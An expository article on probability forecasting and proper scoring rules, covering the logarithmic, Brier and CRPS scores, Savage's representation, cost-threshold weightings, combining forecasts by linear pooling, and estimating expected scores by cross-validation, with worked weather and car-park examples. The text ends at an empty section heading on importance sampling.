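# Choosing and combining probability forecasts by maximising an expected score

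## Forecasts as probability distributions and the scores that grade them

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an uncertain event. Weather services publish such forecasts for rain, epidemiologists for case counts and banks for losses. Statisticians grade them with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. A forecaster who knows the scoring rule can also use it to choose a forecast, by announcing the distribution that would earn the highest score on average. Forecasting then becomes a decision problem in which the act is the announced distribution and the payoff is the score. The problem is harder when several forecasters or models disagree and someone has to merge their probabilities. Many scores are in use, and much of the theory concerns when changing the score changes the best forecast or the best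 way of merging forecasts.

### Predictive distributions

A forecaster announces a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible outcome. For a yes/no event such as rain tomorrow, one number is enough, since a 70% chance of rain leaves a 30% chance of a dry day. For a football match, the distribution is three probabilities (win, draw, loss) that sum to one.

A probability forecast for a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, is a curve. The forecaster can give the density p(x), where the area under the curve over any range is the probability of that range, or the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the probability that the quantity is at or below x. For example, a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C gives a probability of about 68% to the range from 18 to 22°C and about 2% to temperatures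 above 24°C.

Most machine-learning applications still produce point predictions, which are single numbers meant to be close to the true value (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024, *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*). A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Two forecasters can both predict 20°C when one thinks 25°C is very unlikely and the other thinks it is quite possible.

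The drawback of the extra information is that one outcome can hardly ever prove a distribution wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecaster had already given that a 30% chance. A high of 25°C is surprising under the bell curve above, but still possible. Only an outcome to which the forecaster gave no probability refutes the forecast outright.

A long series of forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If 100 unrelated events each had a true chance of 70%, the odds against 40 or fewer of them happening would be more than a billion to one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau with what happened. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter days from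 drier ones but was overconfident when giving high probabilities.

A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day will match the observed frequency, but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Grades must therefore depend on how far the forecasts depart from the long-run frequency, as well as on whether they match the observed frequencies.

### Scoring rules

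A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that grades each forecast with one number, based on the announced distribution P and the outcome y. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat this number as a reward for the forecaster to maximise. Brier treated it as a penalty, as does most of the recent literature, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Multiplying by −1 converts one into the other. The three most important scores appear below as rewards, so higher is better.

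The **logarithmic score** is the logarithm of the probability, or for a quantity the density, that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

S(P, y) = log p(y)

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, not on how they spread the rest over the other outcomes. For a yes/no event, a forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, the best possible value, and one who was certain and wrong scores minus infinity.

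The **Brier score**, or quadratic score, is minus the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not:

S(P, y) = −(p − y)²

With more than two categories, the score is minus the sum of the squared gaps for all of them, S(P, y) = −Σ(p_k − o_k)², where o_k is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. Brier's own formula is the same sum without the minus sign. For a yes/no event, S is exactly twice the simpler version, because the gap for "no rain" is as large as the gap for "rain". *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) adds 1 to S. None of this affects which forecast is best, since adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, but Brier scores from different papers are often not directly comparable.

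The 70% forecast of rain gets a Brier score of −(0.7 − 1)² = −0.09 and a logarithmic score of ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains. If it stays dry, the scores are −(0.7 − 0)² = −0.49 and ln 0.3 = −1.20. The table compares these with the scores of more and less confident forecasts.

| Stated chance of rain | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Logarithmic, rain | Logarithmic, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
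| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | −0.0001 | −0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | −0.000001 | −0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The two scores differ at the bottom right. On a dry day, raising the forecast chance of rain from 99% to 99.9% barely lowers the Brier score, which can never fall below −1, but it lowers the logarithmic score by another 2.3 points. Neyman and Roughgarden interpret the choice between the scores as a value judgment, in which choosing the logarithmic score means regarding 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different probabilities and choosing the Brier score means regarding them as nearly the same.

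For quantities, meteorologists mostly use the **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = −∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. The formula is easier to follow one threshold at a time. Pick a temperature x and ask whether tomorrow's maximum will be at or below it. That is a yes/no event, the forecaster's probability for it is F(x), and the squared term is its Brier penalty. The integral adds up these penalties over every threshold. Gneiting and Raftery also give an equivalent form,

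CRPS(F, y) = ½ E|X − X′| − E|X − y|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E stands for the average. The last term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The first hands back half the average distance between two draws, so a forecaster with a wide distribution does not bear the whole cost of its width. If the forecaster names a single value, the first term vanishes and the score is minus the absolute error. The bell curve around 20°C scores −0.47 if the maximum is exactly 20 and −2.91 if it is 24. The flat statement "20°C" scores 0 and −4. All of these figures are in degrees, which makes the CRPS convenient for comparing a distribution with an old-fashioned single-number forecast.

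Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS also takes account of near misses. Suppose the outcome is 24°C and two forecasters each gave it a probability of 10%. One put the other 90% on 23°C, and the other put it on 5°C. Both get a logarithmic score of −2.30, but on the CRPS the first gets −0.81 and the second −15.39.

A single score is as noisy as a single outcome, so people who compare forecasters average the score over many occasions. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts in which it rained three times. With the sign reversed, the forecasts averaged −0.19 on the two-category formula. Forecasting 30% every time, the best constant forecast for those ten days, would have averaged −0.42, and forecasting an assumed climatological rate of 20% would have averaged −0.44. Gneiting and Raftery caution that averages are directly comparable only over the same set of occasions, because some places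 and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

### The decision problem

Call the distribution that really generates the outcome the true process, and write it P_t. Call the set of forecasts open to the forecaster the decision space, and write it D. The whole problem then fits on one line:

choose P in D to maximise E[S(P, y)], the average score when y comes from P_t

*Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) averages a forecast's score over P_t, the true process that generates the outcome. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) describes scoring as a game in which you quote a distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and you incur a loss that depends on both. It averages the loss over your own beliefs about the outcome. You can always calculate that average, but you can't calculate Yao's exactly because P_t is unknown.

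The answer depends on the score, the true process, the allowed set D, and, when there are several forecasts, the rule for combining them. All three scores above are *proper*, meaning that their average is highest when the forecast equals the distribution that generates the outcome. If D is unrestricted, the solution is therefore P_t under any of the three. The problem is nontrivial only because P_t is unknown and D is usually small.

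It is small, for instance, when the forecaster has nothing to work with except other people's forecasts. Suppose one model gives rain 20% and another gives it 60%. The simplest way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_K P_K, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1

Neyman and Roughgarden open with the example of a meteorologist who has to advise the governor of Florida on an evacuation. Three equally trusted hurricane models put the chance of a direct hit on Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The equal-weight linear pool, which averages the three forecasts, gives 35%. The other formulas they go on to study give different answers, and it isn't obvious whether the governor should prefer one of those.

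A pool of forecasts for a numerical quantity averages their probability curves, which is easy to confuse with averaging their central values. For example, if two bell curves are centred on 15°C and 25°C, each with a standard deviation of 2°C, their equal-weight pool has two humps and puts only about 7% of its probability between 18°C and 22°C. A single bell curve centred on 20°C with the same standard deviation would put 68% there.

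Once the member models are fixed, the combination rule determines which forecasts are possible. A linear pool of a 20% forecast and a 60% forecast can give any probability from 20% to 60%, but none outside that range. If the true chance of rain is 50%, a weight of three quarters on the 60% model and one quarter on the other gives exactly 50%, for an expected Brier score of −0.25. The 60% model alone and the equal-weight pool, which forecasts 40%, both have an expected score of −0.26. If the true chance is 70%, no pool can match it. The best choice puts all the weight on the 60% model, for an expected score of −0.22, compared with −0.21 for the best unrestricted forecast.

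Picking one model and discarding the rest is a special case of pooling in which the chosen model gets a weight of 1. Yao calls such selection potentially unstable and wasteful of information, but in the 70% case it is exactly right. Which case applies depends on P_t, so estimating the expected score is a subject of its own.

### A short history

Brier published his paper in the January 1950 *Monthly Weather Review*. By his account, the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because some forecasters found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would not tempt them to do this. The Weather Bureau's short-range forecasting section had already tried his score on six-hour rain forecasts, and he attributed most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how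 seldom anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

The logarithmic score goes back at least to Good's *Rational Decisions*, a lecture given to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and printed in its journal in 1952. Good proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. It is less clear who first had the general idea of a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to Good, while Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956.

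Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities gave the subject its general theory. He linked each proper score to a convex function, which gives the score a forecaster expects when reporting an honest belief. The paper came out in December, a month after his death, and drew on at least ten years of discussion with the probabilist Bruno de Finetti (Sono, 2006). James Matheson and Robert Winkler introduced the CRPS in 1976.

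Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, approached scoring through the design of experiments. Scientists seldom know clearly what their results are worth, so they may instead choose the experiment they expect to yield the most information. Bernardo showed that this is a case of maximising expected utility, if the decision is which distribution to report. He also proved that, under regularity conditions, a proper score that depends only on the density given to the actual outcome must be logarithmic, up to a scale factor and a term that the forecaster cannot influence. He thought a scientist's conclusions should be judged on that density alone, but atmospheric scientists have argued that forecasts should also get credit for near misses.

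Bernardo and Adrian Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994) made choosing a predictive distribution by expected utility a standard part of Bayesian statistics. It also classified problems by how the true process relates to the candidate models, and Yao and others still use this classification. Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report became their 2007 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, which extended the characterisation of proper scores from categorical outcomes to almost any kind of outcome. Public forecasting tournaments now use the two oldest scores. Good Judgment Open grades its participants with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

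## How a proper score acts as a utility

### Proper and improper scores

Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of the forecast P when the outcome comes from the distribution Q. A score is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. If you believe Q, a proper score gives you no reason to announce anything else. The inequality doesn't depend on whether Q is someone's belief or the true process, so the property that keeps a forecaster honest also makes the true process the best possible forecast.

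Some natural-looking rewards fail this test. The simplest gives forecasters the probability they assigned to what happened, which is p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% and announces p expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This rises with p, so announcing 100% yields 0.70 on average, while announcing 70% yields only 0.58. The same reward also fails for densities. A forecaster who believes in the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) expects 0.28 from announcing it, but 0.38 from announcing a flat density between −0.5 and 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery show that announcing any flat density that extends less than about 0.83 either side of the mean yields more than announcing the bell curve.

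Statisticians have also compared models by adding the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean and preferring the smallest total. This score is improper too, because a forecaster can remove the variance term by claiming to be certain. Even a proper score can become improper when it is rescaled. Weather services report skill scores, which measure the improvement over a reference such as the long-run average. Gneiting and Raftery note that these are generally improper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting a forecast shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

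The Brier score passes. If the true chance is q and you announce p, the expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

and only the last term depends on p, so p = q is the unique best announcement. For the logarithmic score, the expected score q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below q and negative above it, so the maximum is again at p = q. Both are strictly proper. A score that pays 1 when the outcome the forecaster called most likely happens, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly so. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.7 from every announcement above 50%.

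### Savage's representation

Savage's theory describes all proper scores. If the true chance of a yes/no event is q, announcing p has expected score qS(p, 1) + (1 − q)S(p, 0). For a fixed p, this is a straight line in q that runs from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1. The score is proper if, at each q, no line is higher than the one for the announcement p = q. Let G(q) be the height of that line at q, which is the best possible expected score when the chance is q. Since G is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, it is convex (it never bends downwards), and the line for each announcement p is a tangent that touches G at q = p without crossing it.

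You can also start from the curve. Take any convex G and draw the tangent at the announced p. If the event happens, pay the forecaster the height of the tangent at the right-hand end:

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

If the event doesn't happen, pay the height of the same tangent at the left-hand end:

S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p)

A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no announcement gives a higher expected score than p = q, and the score is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, the score is strictly proper.

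The curve for the Brier score is G(p) = −p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 its height is −0.21 and its slope is 0.4, so the tangent reaches −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 at p = 0. These are the scores of a 70% forecast on a wet day and a dry day. The slope is the difference between them, which is how much the forecaster's score depends on the event. For the Brier score the slope is 2p − 1. For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and the slope is ln(p/(1 − p)), whose magnitude grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

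With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a bowl over the set of all distributions and the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the score as the height of this plane at the corner where the outcome that occurred has probability 1.

### Entropy and divergence

G(Q) is the expected score from forecasting Q when Q is the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery call G the entropy function of the score, but writers who treat scores as penalties use that name for −G. For the logarithmic score, −G is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

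The divergence is what a forecaster loses on average by announcing P when the outcome comes from Q:

d(P, Q) = G(Q) − S(P, Q)

The expected score lost by forecasting p when the probability is q is the vertical gap on the graph, at q, between the curve and the tangent at p. For the Brier score the gap is (p − q)². For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over outcomes of q log(q/p). For the CRPS it is the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, integrated over all values of the quantity.

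Rearranging the definition gives S(P, Q) = G(Q) − d(P, Q). The forecaster can't influence G(Q), so choosing the forecast in D with the highest expected score is the same as choosing the one with the smallest divergence from P_t. Average scores are comparable only over the same occasions because G(Q) depends on the events being forecast. On the Brier score, a perfect forecaster averages −0.25 on coin tosses and about −0.01 on events with a 1% chance. A forecaster who averages −0.05 on the 1% events is therefore doing badly, despite scoring better than a perfect forecaster of coin tosses.

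### Scores and decisions

A score can come from a decision that has nothing to do with forecasting. Suppose you must choose an act a, and U(a, y) is your utility when the outcome is y. Let a_P be the best act for someone who believes P. Now score the forecast P by what you get when you act on it:

S(P, y) = U(a_P, y)

If the outcome comes from Q, the expected score of P is the expected utility of a_P. That can't be higher than the expected utility of a_Q, the best act under Q, which is the expected score of Q. So S(P, Q) ≤ S(Q, Q) and the score is proper. Dawid and Musio give this argument and conclude that the theory of proper scores covers a large part of statistical decision theory.

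Any proper score also defines a decision problem in which the acts are the distributions themselves and the utility of an act is its score. The best act for someone who believes Q is then Q. Acting on a forecast P means announcing P, so this decision problem gives back the original score. In *Persuasive Privacy*, Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026) apply this construction and its converse to data releases. They credit the converse, which builds a proper score from a decision problem, to a 2004 paper by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid. They treat the threat to privacy as a decision by someone who exploits the released data, and the equivalence lets them work with a proper score of that person's beliefs instead of listing the ways that person might misuse the data.

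*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deciding each evening whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night without frost loses 10, not salting on a freezing night loses 100, and the other two combinations lose nothing. If the chance of frost is q, not salting loses 100q on average and salting loses 10(1 − q), so salting is better when q is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. (The paper gives 10%, which would be exact if salting also lost 10 on freezing nights.) The induced score is therefore −10 for a forecast above 1/11 on a night without frost, −100 for a forecast at or below 1/11 on a freezing night, and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 20% and 90% lead to the same act and so always get the same score. Its curve G is two straight lines that meet in a kink at 1/11.

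The example also shows how much forecasts can be worth. Wu and colleagues let the chance of frost be 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each on a quarter of nights. A manager who knows only the average, about 8%, never salts and loses 7.96 a night. A manager who knows each night's chance salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69, so the forecasts are worth 2.27 a night. Such a gain is never negative in any decision problem, because G is convex and so its average over several beliefs is at least its value at the average belief. Under the logarithmic score, the gain is mutual information.

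Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, calls two decision problems equivalent if one comes from the other by multiplying all losses by a positive constant and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. Equivalent problems have the same best acts, and their divergences differ only by the constant factor. For example, if frost always bursts a pipe, whether or not anyone salts, the manager can ignore the plumber's bill when deciding whether to salt.

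Because scores and decisions are interchangeable, a score can measure how much users lose by acting on badly calibrated forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) groups the occasions by the forecast announced and compares what users got with what they would have got by acting on the observed frequency in each group. It proves that this shortfall equals the average divergence between the forecasts and those frequencies, calculated with the score that the users' decision induces. Suppose the forecast was 5% on 100 nights and it froze on 20 of them. The manager didn't salt and lost an average of 20 a night, when salting would have cost 8, so the shortfall is 12 a night. If it had frozen on 8 of the 100 nights, the forecast would still have been wrong, but the manager would have lost nothing by acting on it. The paper also proves that forecasts whose calibration error vanishes under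 the Brier score leave no such shortfall in the long run for any user with bounded utilities.

### Cost thresholds

For yes/no events, every proper score is a sum of the payoffs from small decisions like the one in the car park. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009), Emir Shuford and colleagues studied this representation in 1966 and Mark Schervish generalised it in 1989.

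Take a user who can pay c for protection against a damage of 1. Protecting is worthwhile if the chance of damage is above c, so c is the user's threshold. Adding c to the payoff whenever the event happens changes nothing that matters, by Dawid's rule, and leaves a simple table. A missed event costs 1 − c, a false alarm costs c, and a correct decision costs nothing. Now imagine a crowd of users with different thresholds who all act on the same announcement p, and let w(c) be the weight given to users with threshold c. If the event happens, the losers are those with thresholds above p, who didn't protect themselves. If it doesn't, they are those with thresholds below p, who paid for nothing. The crowd's total payoff is

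S(p, 1) = −∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from p to 1

S(p, 0) = −∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to p

With the constant weight w(c) = 2, the integrals are −(1 − p)² and −p², which is the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrands simplify to 1/c and 1/(1 − c), giving ln p and ln(1 − p), which is the logarithmic score.

Savage's formulas show why other proper scores must have the same form. The derivative of S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) is (1 − p)G″(p), and the derivative of S(p, 0) is −pG″(p). Integrating these gives the two formulas above with w = G″, apart from a constant for each outcome. The weights can't be negative because G is convex. Where G has a kink, there is a lump of weight equal to the jump in slope. In the car park the slope jumps from −100 to +10 at c = 1/11, so the lump is 110. Multiplying it by 10/11 and 1/11 gives the manager's two costs, 100 and 10.

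The same picture gives the loss from a wrong forecast. If you announce p when the truth is q, users with thresholds outside the gap between p and q do what they would have done anyway. Those inside the gap make the wrong choice, and each loses |q − c|. The divergence is the sum of these losses:

d(p, q) = ∫ |q − c| w(c) dc, over the thresholds between p and q

The table applies this to three mistakes. The logarithmic losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

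| Announced | True chance | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Car-park loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 0 |
| 8% | 15% | 0.0049 | 0.0270 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.0204 | 0 |

By the Brier score, announcing 40% instead of 50% is more than 120 times as bad as announcing 0.1% instead of 1%. By the logarithmic score it is less than one and a half times as bad, and the mistake in the middle row is the worst of the three. The results differ because the two scores weight thresholds differently. Near 50% the logarithmic weight is about 4, twice the Brier weight, so the logarithmic loss in the last row is about twice the Brier loss. At a threshold of 0.5% the logarithmic weight is about 200, while the Brier weight is still 2.

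Whether 0.1% is a bad forecast when the truth is 1% depends on who uses it. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain reaches 30% would leave it at home under either forecast, so the error does no harm. A town that can spend 1 million on a flood barrier to prevent 200 million of damage should build if the chance of a flood is above 0.5%. If the forecast is 0.1%, the town doesn't build, and its expected loss is 2 million instead of 1 million. Neyman and Roughgarden remark that the choice of score is a value judgment about probabilities, which can therefore be restated as a judgment about which users matter.

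In the threshold form, the forecast affects the loss at any one threshold only by which side of it the forecast falls on. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this to estimate the average score of a classifier whose probabilities are hidden. For each case, the evaluator asks only whether the probability reaches some threshold, and the estimate is unbiased.

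### The case for the logarithmic score

By Bernardo's theorem, the logarithmic score is essentially the only choice for anyone who thinks a forecaster should be judged only on the probability they gave to what happened. Most of statistics already uses this score, since the method of maximum likelihood chooses a model's parameters to maximise the average logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score also measures how fast a gambler's wealth grows. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a gambler who is offered even odds and bets all available wealth, a fraction q on "yes" and 1 − q on "no". Wealth is multiplied by 2q if the event happens and by 2(1 − q) if it doesn't, so a gambler with 100 and q = 0.8 ends up with 160 or 40. The logarithm of the multiplier is the logarithmic score plus a constant. Expected growth is therefore highest when q is the true probability,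 and the shortfall from any other q is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Changing the bookmaker's odds changes every forecaster's expected growth by the same amount, so the shortfall stays the same. If the true chance is 50%, a gambler who bets on 50% keeps the 100. One who bets on 40% loses an expected 0.0204 nats of growth a round, and after 100 rounds typically has about 13 left.

This is a good argument for someone whose gains and losses compound. It's weaker for a town with one flood barrier, or for anyone who stakes a fixed sum each time, because their money doesn't multiply from round to round.

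The gambling picture also shows how harsh the score can be. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens has lost everything, and no later success can restore the average score. This is arguably fair if the forecaster believed the event was impossible, but zeros often come from the method instead. If a weather service runs its model 50 times and no run produces more than 80 mm of rain, the raw frequency of such rain is zero. Tammet and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping every forecast between one in a million and one minus that, as practitioners often do, but the size of the worst penalty then depends on the limit they choose.

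A forecaster who uses a density to predict a quantity that takes only certain values can get an artificially high score by putting a very narrow spike on each of them. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting competition presented at a workshop in Southampton in 2005. When someone fits a model by maximising the logarithmic score, a single outlier can typically have an unlimited effect on the result. Dawid and Musio show that the Brier score limits that effect under mild conditions.

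### The case for kernel scores

The Brier score and the CRPS belong to a family that starts from a measure L(x, x′) of how different two outcomes are. The kernel score is

S(P, y) = ½ E[L(X, X′)] − E[L(X, y)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The function L must be symmetric and what mathematicians call negative definite: for any outcomes x₁, …, x_n and any numbers a₁, …, a_n that sum to zero, the sum of a_i a_j L(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is never positive. That condition makes the score proper. If L is the absolute difference between two numbers, the result is the CRPS. If L is 1 for different outcomes and 0 for identical ones, a yes/no event gives ½ × 2p(1 − p) − (1 − p) = −(1 − p)² when the event happens, which is the Brier score. Replacing the absolute difference by the distance between two points in space gives the energy score, which grades forecasts of several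 quantities at once.

The divergence of a kernel score is

d(P, Q) = E[L(X, Y)] − ½ E[L(X, X′)] − ½ E[L(Y, Y′)]

with X and X′ from P and Y and Y′ from Q. Swapping P and Q changes nothing. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, only kernel scores have this symmetry, and that the square root of the divergence then behaves like an ordinary distance. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, counts this as a strong point in their favour when one wants to measure how far several forecasts are from each other, since it would be odd if the answer depended on which forecast came first.

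The argument is less persuasive when one of the two distributions is the truth. Announcing 0.1% when the truth is 1% lowers the expected logarithmic score by 0.0141 nats, and the reverse mistake lowers it by 0.0067. The Brier score penalises both mistakes by 0.000081, but a town that failed to build its barrier is unlikely to see them as equal.

Kernel scores have practical advantages. A forecast that gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of −1, the worst possible, and the CRPS stays finite when a forecast rules out the value that occurs. The forecaster doesn't need a density, and fifty runs of a weather model are enough, because the formula uses only averages of L over draws. The CRPS also gives credit for near misses. It adds up Brier scores over every value of the quantity, so it weights all temperature limits and all cost thresholds evenly, and a town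 with a threshold of 0.5% has very little effect on the score.

The CRPS has another drawback when it is averaged over places that differ in predictability. A perfect bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of about −0.56σ. A station where σ is twice as large therefore contributes twice as much to the average, and a model that is slightly better there can outrank one that is better everywhere else. David Bolin and Jonas Wallin proposed a rescaled version in 2023 to correct this.

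### Building a score from the user's costs

If you know who will use the forecasts, you can choose w(c) to suit them. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk models. The ordinary Brier score gives a 5% treatment threshold the same weight as a 95% one, although for most diseases no doctor would wait for a 95% risk before treating. The weighted version puts the weight on plausible thresholds.

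*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) grades the probabilities that AI agents give for completing a task. It weights each threshold c in proportion to c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, and letting both fall to zero gives the weights of the logarithmic score. Setting α = 3 and β = 1 puts more weight on high thresholds, so an agent that was certain of success and failed loses three times as much as one that was certain of failure and succeeded.

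A measure can imply costs even if nobody designed it with costs in mind. Doctors often judge a risk model by the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who falls ill than to a random patient who doesn't. David Hand showed that, for a calibrated model, this probability is a mixture of cost-weighted errors, with a distribution of costs that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls undesirable.

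Tailoring a score to some thresholds can leave forecasters with no reason to be careful about other probabilities, as the car park example showed. Suppose a hospital spreads all the weight evenly over thresholds from 5% to 20%. Announcing 8% when the truth is 15% lowers the expected score, but announcing 40% when the truth is 50% does not, and neither does announcing 0.1% when the truth is 1%. If the hospital later adopts a treatment with a threshold of 45%, it will be relying on probabilities that nobody has been checking. A score is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds has some weight, so the hospital would do better to spread a little weight over the whole range and keep most of it between 5% and 20%. Scores that put extra weight on extreme outcomes need similar care.

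The users of a public forecast do not share a single set of costs. The same rain forecast goes to cyclists, farmers and reservoir engineers, whose thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so any choice of w favours some of them over others. The Brier score's even weighting, for example, serves cyclists much better than engineers.

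## Estimating the expected score when the true process is unknown

The best forecast has the highest expected score under the true process P_t, but nobody knows P_t. Forecasters have to replace it with their own beliefs, a record of past outcomes, or a set of processes they can't rule out. The sensible choice depends partly on how the true process relates to the models they already have.

### Three views of the true process

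Bernardo and Smith's classification starts from a list of candidate models. In the M-closed view, one model on the list is the true process, but you don't know which. For example, someone picks one of three loaded dice, and you know how each is loaded but see only the rolls. In the M-complete view, you have a model that you believe describes the true process, but it isn't on the list. You use the listed models only because they are easier to run or explain. A weather service might trust a simulation that takes hours on a supercomputer but need a simple formula for a phone app. In the M-open view, the true process isn't on the list and you can't write it down, perhaps because you lack the time or expertise. Most forecasts of sales or epidemics are like this.

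The M-closed view takes the expected score over the average of the listed models' predictions, weighted by the probability that each model is the true one. The M-complete view takes it over the prediction of the model you believe. The M-open view has no distribution to take the expectation over, so you have to use past outcomes instead. Yao considers the first two views simplifications, since there is little reason to think that any model is true except in rare cases such as computer simulations.

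### Averaging over your own beliefs

You can replace P_t with B, the distribution that describes everything you believe about the outcome. If you are free to announce any distribution, maximising the expected score then returns B itself, whichever strictly proper score you use.

If you believe that one of the listed models is true, your belief is a weighted average of their predictions. Yao shows that maximising the expected logarithmic score under this belief, over all linear pools, gives back the same weights, which are those of Bayesian model averaging.

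The choice of score starts to matter when the decision space doesn't include your belief. Suppose you believe the two-humped temperature forecast, with humps centred on 15°C and 25°C, but have to publish a single bell curve. Maximising the expected logarithmic score gives the curve with the same mean and standard deviation as your belief, 20°C and about 5.4°C. Another score can give a different curve.

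You can't use this method to check whether your belief is accurate. The score you expect from announcing B is G(B), which depends only on how sure you are. Someone who is 99% sure of rain expects a Brier score of about −0.01, but if the true chance is 70%, that forecast averages −0.29. Someone who believes 70% expects −0.21, which is also what their forecast averages. Comparing forecasters by the scores they expect for themselves would therefore favour the overconfident ones.

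### Leave-one-out cross-validation

If conditions stay the same, past outcomes are draws from the true process, so you can estimate an expected score by averaging over them without describing the process. But the model has usually been fitted to those same outcomes, so the average overstates how well it will forecast new ones. Suppose you estimate a mean from n observations with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error is 1 − 1/n on the observations you used and 1 + 1/n on new ones. With ten observations, these errors are 0.9 and 1.1. The gap grows as you estimate more quantities from the same data.

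Leave-one-out cross-validation removes this advantage. You set aside one case, fit the model to the others, forecast the missing case and score the forecast. You then put the case back and repeat the procedure for the next one. The estimate is the average

(1/n) Σ S(P₋ᵢ, yᵢ)

where P₋ᵢ is the forecast made without case i.

Suppose it rains on three of ten days. Model A assumes that the chance of rain is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible at the start. After r rainy days out of n, it forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). Model B always forecasts 50%. If A is fitted to all ten days, it forecasts rain with probability 4/12, and its average logarithmic score on those days is −0.613, better than B's −0.693. If each day is instead left out in turn and forecast from the other nine, A's score is worse. For each rainy day, two of the other nine days were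 rainy, so A forecasts rain with probability 3/11. For each dry day, three of the other nine were rainy, so A forecasts dry weather with probability 7/11. A's average score falls to −0.706, slightly worse than B's. Three rainy days in ten are too few to show that A's estimated chance is better than assuming 50%.

When there are many cases, leaving out a tenth of the data at a time reduces computation, because the model is refitted only ten times. Each fit uses less data than the final model will, so the estimated score is usually slightly too low.

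### The importance-sampling shortcut

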